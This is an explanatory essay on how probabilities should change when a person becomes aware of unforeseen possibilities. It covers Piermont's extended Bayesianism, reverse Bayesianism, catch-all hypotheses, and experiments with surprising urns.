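The first condition applies the constraint to the old events. If F has positive probability before and after, the second condition becomes P(E)/P(F) ≤ Q(E)/Q(F). The evidence has ruled out no part of E but may have ruled out part of F, so E cannot become less likely relative to F. If the evidence has ruled out no part of F either, the inequality also holds with E and F swapped, so the ratio must stay the same. In the example, A stayed twice as likely as B but went from twice to four times as likely as C. A posterior of (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) would violate the second condition, because A would have become less likely relative to C.

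To prove that the two conditions are enough, Piermont reconstructs the hidden middle row. The patient's probability for A rose from 1/2 to 4/7, so the evidence must have had probability (1/2)/(4/7), or 7/8. C1 ended at 1/7, so it started at 7/8 × 1/7, or 1/8. That leaves 1/8 of C's original 1/4 for C2. The second condition ensures that such a remainder is never negative. (On a countably infinite space, the ratios must also satisfy the bound that ruled out Piermont's earlier example.) Diaconis and Zabell built their larger model in much the same way, but they could invent whatever evidence they liked. The second condition is needed here because we know which old events the evidence leaves whole.

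If the person discovers nothing new, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning. The rule also covers a series of discoveries. Suppose someone gives X and Y probability 1/2 each. She learns that X has two forms and that one is false, and moves to 1/3 for X and 2/3 for Y. She then learns the same about Y and returns to 1/2 each. Conditioning a single extended prior, with 1/4 on each of the four forms, gives all of these probabilities. Piermont proved that such a prior always exists if no piece of evidence was impossible when it arrived.

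### Testing the rule with bets

Suppose the patient can choose between a bet that pays £100 if he has A and one that pays £240 if he has C. Before the call they are worth £50 and £60 to him, so he prefers the bet on C. Afterwards they are worth about £57 and £34, so he prefers the bet on A. Extended Bayesianism allows this reversal because the bet on C covers C2, which the evidence has discarded. C2 never had a probability of its own, so Piermont has to adapt the term "discarded". A new event counts as discarded if it is null after the evidence and every old event that contains it had positive probability.

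A bet that pays £100 if he has A or B was worth £75 before the call, so he preferred it to the bet on C. He must still prefer it after the call, because the evidence discarded no part of A or B. Piermont proved that this pattern characterises extended Bayesianism. If a person maximises expected utility and the evidence was not impossible, she follows the rule if and only if, whenever she reverses a preference between two bets on old events, the bet she used to prefer covers a discarded event.

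The constraint follows from this. Suppose the detective gives Drew zero probability and later gives him a positive probability. At first she values a bet on Drew no more than a bet on a contradiction, which can never win, and later she prefers the bet on Drew. The bet on the contradiction has lost appeal relative to the bet on Drew, even though a contradiction contains no possibilities that she could have discarded.

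An experimenter running this test would have to be careful, because describing a bet can make someone aware of a possibility. In an appendix, Piermont has people bet on sentences instead of sets of states, and at each stage offers them only sentences in terms they already understand.

### When an unforeseen event counts as impossible

Neither Bayes' rule nor extended Bayesianism restricts beliefs after null evidence. But unforeseen evidence had no prior probability, so Piermont needs another way to decide whether it was null. The *outer measure* of a new event is the lowest prior probability of any old event that contains it. For C2 it is 1/4, the probability of C. For "A, B or C1" it is 1, because the only old event that contains all three is the whole state space. On a finite space, the outer measure is the highest probability that any extension of the prior could give the new event. If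 it is zero, every extension gives the event probability zero, so the event counts as null and the person's beliefs after learning it are unrestricted.

So a new event can count as impossible before the person has considered whether it is likely. Suppose the detective learns that some firms sell false alibis, which had never occurred to her, and that Drew is a customer of one. The new event "Drew did it and bought his alibi" is contained in "it was Drew", so its outer measure is zero. But Drew's being a customer is not impossible, because he could be one whoever the thief is. The rule therefore applies to this news and keeps the probability of his guilt at zero, even though she ruled him out only because she thought his alibi was beyond question and she now has a reason to question it.

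### A new dimension

In the diagnosis example, the evidence contained two of the old events, A and B. Suppose the patient instead learns from the doctor that he carries a gene he had never heard of. People with any of the three diseases may or may not carry it, so the evidence overlaps A, B and C but contains none of them. The second condition applies only to old events contained in the evidence, so it doesn't apply here. Only absolute continuity still constrains the patient, who may adopt any posterior that gives no probability to diseases he had already ruled out.

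For example, he could end up giving C a probability of 0.8:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Assumed share who carry the gene** | 1/16 | 1/8 | all |
| **Product** | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| **Posterior** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

He could have made A or B the favourite by choosing other shares. Piermont calls learning such evidence a paradigm shift because it can change how a person sees everything she had already considered.

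Less dramatic evidence can have the same structure. In *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules*, Dietrich, List and Bradley (2014) recount how the economist Kotaro Suzumura got his first post at a British university. Terence Gorman telephoned him with the result of his interview, but Gorman had a very thick accent and Suzumura was not a native speaker of English. Suzumura thought he had probably been offered the job, and rang Amartya Sen to make sure. To treat Gorman's call as conditioning, we would need Suzumura's prior probabilities for all the sounds he might have heard. He almost certainly had none, and had probably never heard an accent like Gorman's. The sounds are a new dimension, since he might have heard any of them whether or not he had the job. Extended Bayesianism therefore allows him to assign any probability to having the job, as long as he had not ruled it out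 before the call.

Dietrich and colleagues treat what he learned as a requirement on his new beliefs, such as that the job now has probability 75 per cent, so they don't have to invent a prior over sounds. If he meets this requirement and keeps every conditional probability that it does not bear on, he follows Jeffrey's rule. This description is more realistic, but it does not explain why he should arrive at 75 per cent rather than 55.

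Piermont considers the weakness of extended Bayesianism a virtue. The rule limits how a person interprets new evidence only insofar as the evidence relates to possibilities she already had in mind, and leaves her free to add other criteria that suit the case. This seems right about the ratios. The patient cannot work out by logic whether a gene goes with A or with C, and he should ask a geneticist. It is harder to see why what was ruled out must stay ruled out when everything else is open to revision. If a new dimension can make an unlikely disease the most likely one, it could presumably also undermine his reasons for ruling out another.

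The usual arguments for the constraint are also weaker here. The bookmaker could exploit the detective because he knew how she planned to respond to a wool fibre, but nobody can plan a response to evidence she has not conceived of. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew applied the standard arguments for conditioning to awareness growth. He found that, although these arguments agree about how to respond to evidence, they support different rules for awareness growth. In extended Bayesianism, the constraint comes from the first step, in which the person extends her prior without changing any old probability, so the constraint depends on whether those probabilities should stay the same after a discovery.

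### Keeping the old proportions

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when a person becomes aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. They called this *reverse Bayesianism*. If the detective hears of Evans and gives him a probability of 0.3, she must multiply the others by 0.7, so Adams goes from 0.6 to 0.42, and Brown and Clark go from 0.2 to 0.14 each. If she then learned that it was not Evans, conditioning would restore her original probabilities, which explains the name. Drew stays at zero, because zero multiplied by 0.7 is still zero.

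Karni and Vierø construct the states from actions and their consequences. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, illustrate this with a student choosing between two graduate schools, each of which might lead to a job at a research university or a teaching college. A state specifies where each school would lead, so there are four states. If she realises that she might also end up in the private sector, there are nine. The probabilities of the four old states must stay in the same proportions to one another, and the five new states share whatever probability she takes from the old ones.

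The principle does not determine how much that should be. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the principle to discoveries that also rule out some old states. Only the surviving states then keep their relative probabilities.

Piermont distinguishes discoveries that add states, as with Evans, from those that divide existing ones, as with C1 and C2. When a discovery only divides states, the probabilities of the old events must still sum to 1, so if their ratios stay constant, the probabilities do too. This is the first step of extended Bayesianism. Reverse Bayesianism is then the special case in which the person discovers something and the evidence excludes nothing.

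### Discoveries that are also evidence

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson deny that reverse Bayesianism is a general requirement of rationality and defend a more restricted principle. An example from Piermont shows why someone might object to reverse Bayesianism. A card player is fairly sure that he and his opponent both know the rules, but her moves make no sense under them, so he thinks she is probably irrational. He then discovers that the game has two variants. Although he learns nothing about the rules of either, he now thinks it much more likely that she is playing sensibly by the rules she has in mind. The ratio of his probabilities for "she is rational" and "she is irrational" has changed, and it is hard to say he has made a mistake.

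A defender could reply that the player has in fact learned that a variant exists, and has conditioned on that. But the variant's existence is compatible with her being rational and with her being irrational, so it is a new dimension. Any change in the ratio would then be permissible, and the principle would allow almost any conclusion the player might have reached.

The philosopher Anna Mahtani raised another kind of counterexample, in which two descriptions pick out the same event until a discovery separates them. Suppose Adams is the only person the detective knows of who had a key. "It was Adams" and "it was someone with a key" are then true in the same states, and both are three times as likely as "it was Brown". Evans turns out to have had a key too. If the detective gives him a probability of 0.3, Adams is still three times as likely as Brown, but "someone with a key" now has probability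 0.72 and is about five times as likely as Brown. She can keep both ratios only if she gives Evans a probability of zero.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, concludes from Mahtani's cases that the person first has to work out how her old possibilities correspond to her new ones, and only then can a principle such as reverse Bayesianism apply to her probabilities. For the detective, the first step is easy if she was thinking of Adams as a person and the key was incidental. If her evidence was about the key (for example, a lock opened without damage), she should keep the probability of "someone with a key" and divide it between Adams and Evans. Both answers preserve some of the old ratios, so the principle does not determine which is right.

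Schipper (2025) accepts that a discovery may lead a person to give up her prior altogether, and models this by combining reverse Bayesianism with Ortoleva's weighted list of priors. When she becomes aware of something new, she uses reverse Bayesianism to adjust every prior on the list and its weight, then adopts the prior with the greatest weight. If this is not the prior she held before, her old ratios may change. The new prior might also give a positive probability to something the old one had ruled out, so the constraint could fail for the same reason it did for the doctor.

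### Leaving room for theories nobody has formulated

The detective could have prepared for Evans by reserving some probability for "someone I have not thought of". Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, develop this idea for scientific theories. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses. Under the first, the kitchen takes the required precautions and each dish has a 1 per cent chance of being infected. Under the second, it does not take them and the chance is 20 per cent. All five tests are positive. The probability of this result was 1 in 10 billion under the first hypothesis and about 1 in 3,000 under the second, so if she thought them equally likely beforehand, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen does not take the precautions.

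The result was so improbable under both hypotheses that she thinks of a third, that the test strips are contaminated and would show positive for anything. Under this hypothesis, five positives were certain. If she gives all three equal priors, contaminated strips come out 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen. Even if she had thought contamination a thousand times less probable than a careless kitchen beforehand, it would still come out about three times as probable.

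Ordinary conditioning cannot lead her to the hypothesis that the strips were contaminated. The probabilities of her two original hypotheses added up to 1, so Wenmackers and Romeijn argue that she must have given this one zero once we include it in the model. They therefore add a *catch-all hypothesis*, that none of the theories formulated so far is true, and give it a positive probability. When someone thinks of a new theory, she takes its prior out of the catch-all's, as if she had thought of it at the start, and works out how well it accounts for the evidence she already has. The ratio between the probabilities of the two old hypotheses does not change. The constraint also holds, because the new theory was part of an event with positive probability.

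Earman worried that each new theory would start with a lower probability than the last. If the catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", has probability 0.1 and each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth starts at about 1 in 10,000. Wenmackers and Romeijn, following Abner Shimony, reply that the catch-all should have no definite probability, so there is no fixed amount for new theories to use up. The content of "none of the above" gives no basis for choosing its probability, or for working out how likely five positive tests would be if it were true.

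As a result, the inspector can say how probable each hypothesis is only if she assumes that the true one is on her list. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this. For most purposes she can leave the catch-all unmentioned and return to it when a new theory comes up. But if she has to decide whether to close the restaurant, she must either act as though her list were complete or assign the catch-all a probability, and they concede that assigning one brings back Earman's worry. A catch-all would have made room for Evans but not for Drew, because it does not cover theories that she has considered and ruled out.

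### Experiments with surprising urns

Becker and colleagues tested whether people keep the old proportions. In their first experiment, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws, with replacement, from an urn of 60 balls. A prize of 80 tokens was attached to 24 of the balls and a prize of 190 to the other 36, but the participants did not know how many there were of each. They estimated the probability of each prize, with payments that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then produced a second urn, which held 15 balls with a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens. They showed one of these balls, emptied the second urn into the first and asked everyone for new estimates.

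With full information, the probability of 80 tokens would have fallen by 8 percentage points and that of 190 tokens by 12. Across the four groups, the average estimate fell by 7.5 to 10.2 points for 80 tokens and by 10.8 to 13.6 points for 190 tokens. The average ratio between the two estimates hardly changed. The change was not statistically significant in three groups, and in the fourth it was significant but very small. But only 10 out of 100 people in that fourth group kept the ratio exactly the same.

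Before the surprise, 327 of the 344 gave estimates that added up to exactly 1, which left no room for any other prize. These included 182 of the 193 who had been told that new kinds of ball might be added at any point. The experimenters had told the other 151 that the urn contained "two and only two prizes". The 182 may just have been describing the urn as it was. But the group told about possible additions also asked for more to sell the right to a draw, about 137 tokens on average compared with 110 in the other group, so some of them may have been hoping for a prize their estimates gave no probability. Becker and colleagues interpret the higher prices as hope outweighing fear, but caution that people tend to ask more for uncertain prospects when they are selling.

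In the second experiment, 174 people at Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns. After every draw, they estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles were each colour they had seen, and how many were any other colour. When a new colour appeared, the ratios between the estimates for the old colours did not change significantly in any of nine tests, after correction for the number of tests. Many participants had left their old estimates unchanged, which a button on the screen made easy. About a third still expected a new colour after the last draw.

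These participants were asked directly about a catch-all for unseen colours, and they did not take a new colour's probability entirely from it. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) report that after a new colour appeared, the probability participants gave it plus what they still kept for unseen colours was more than they had kept for unseen colours before. The researchers attribute this to a well-known bias in which people give a possibility more probability once someone has spelled it out. But some increase is reasonable, since drawing a marble of a new colour is evidence that such marbles are common.

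Becker (2023), in *Elicitation of beliefs in light of decision environment changes*, acknowledges a weakness in both experiments. The new balls carried no information about the old ones, so someone who had stopped thinking about the old ones would also have kept their ratio constant. The follow-up therefore used urns whose contents might change completely. Its 241 participants drew 40 marbles from each of three urns, knowing that the change could come after the 30th draw in the first urn, the 20th in the second and the 10th in the third. About half also knew that the new contents would be five equally common colours. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025), in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, found that when such a change was possible, people eventually replaced their beliefs about the urn's contents with completely different ones. Inertia alone therefore does not explain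 why people keep old ratios. But since the participants knew that the contents might change, an ordinary Bayesian with one hypothesis for each possible set of contents could have done the same.

The first experiment bears most closely on the constraint. The 151 participants who knew that the urn held only two prizes had good reason to assign probability zero to a third, and a few minutes later they assigned it a positive probability. They broke no rule, because the experimenters had changed the urn in between, so the two estimates were about its contents at different times.
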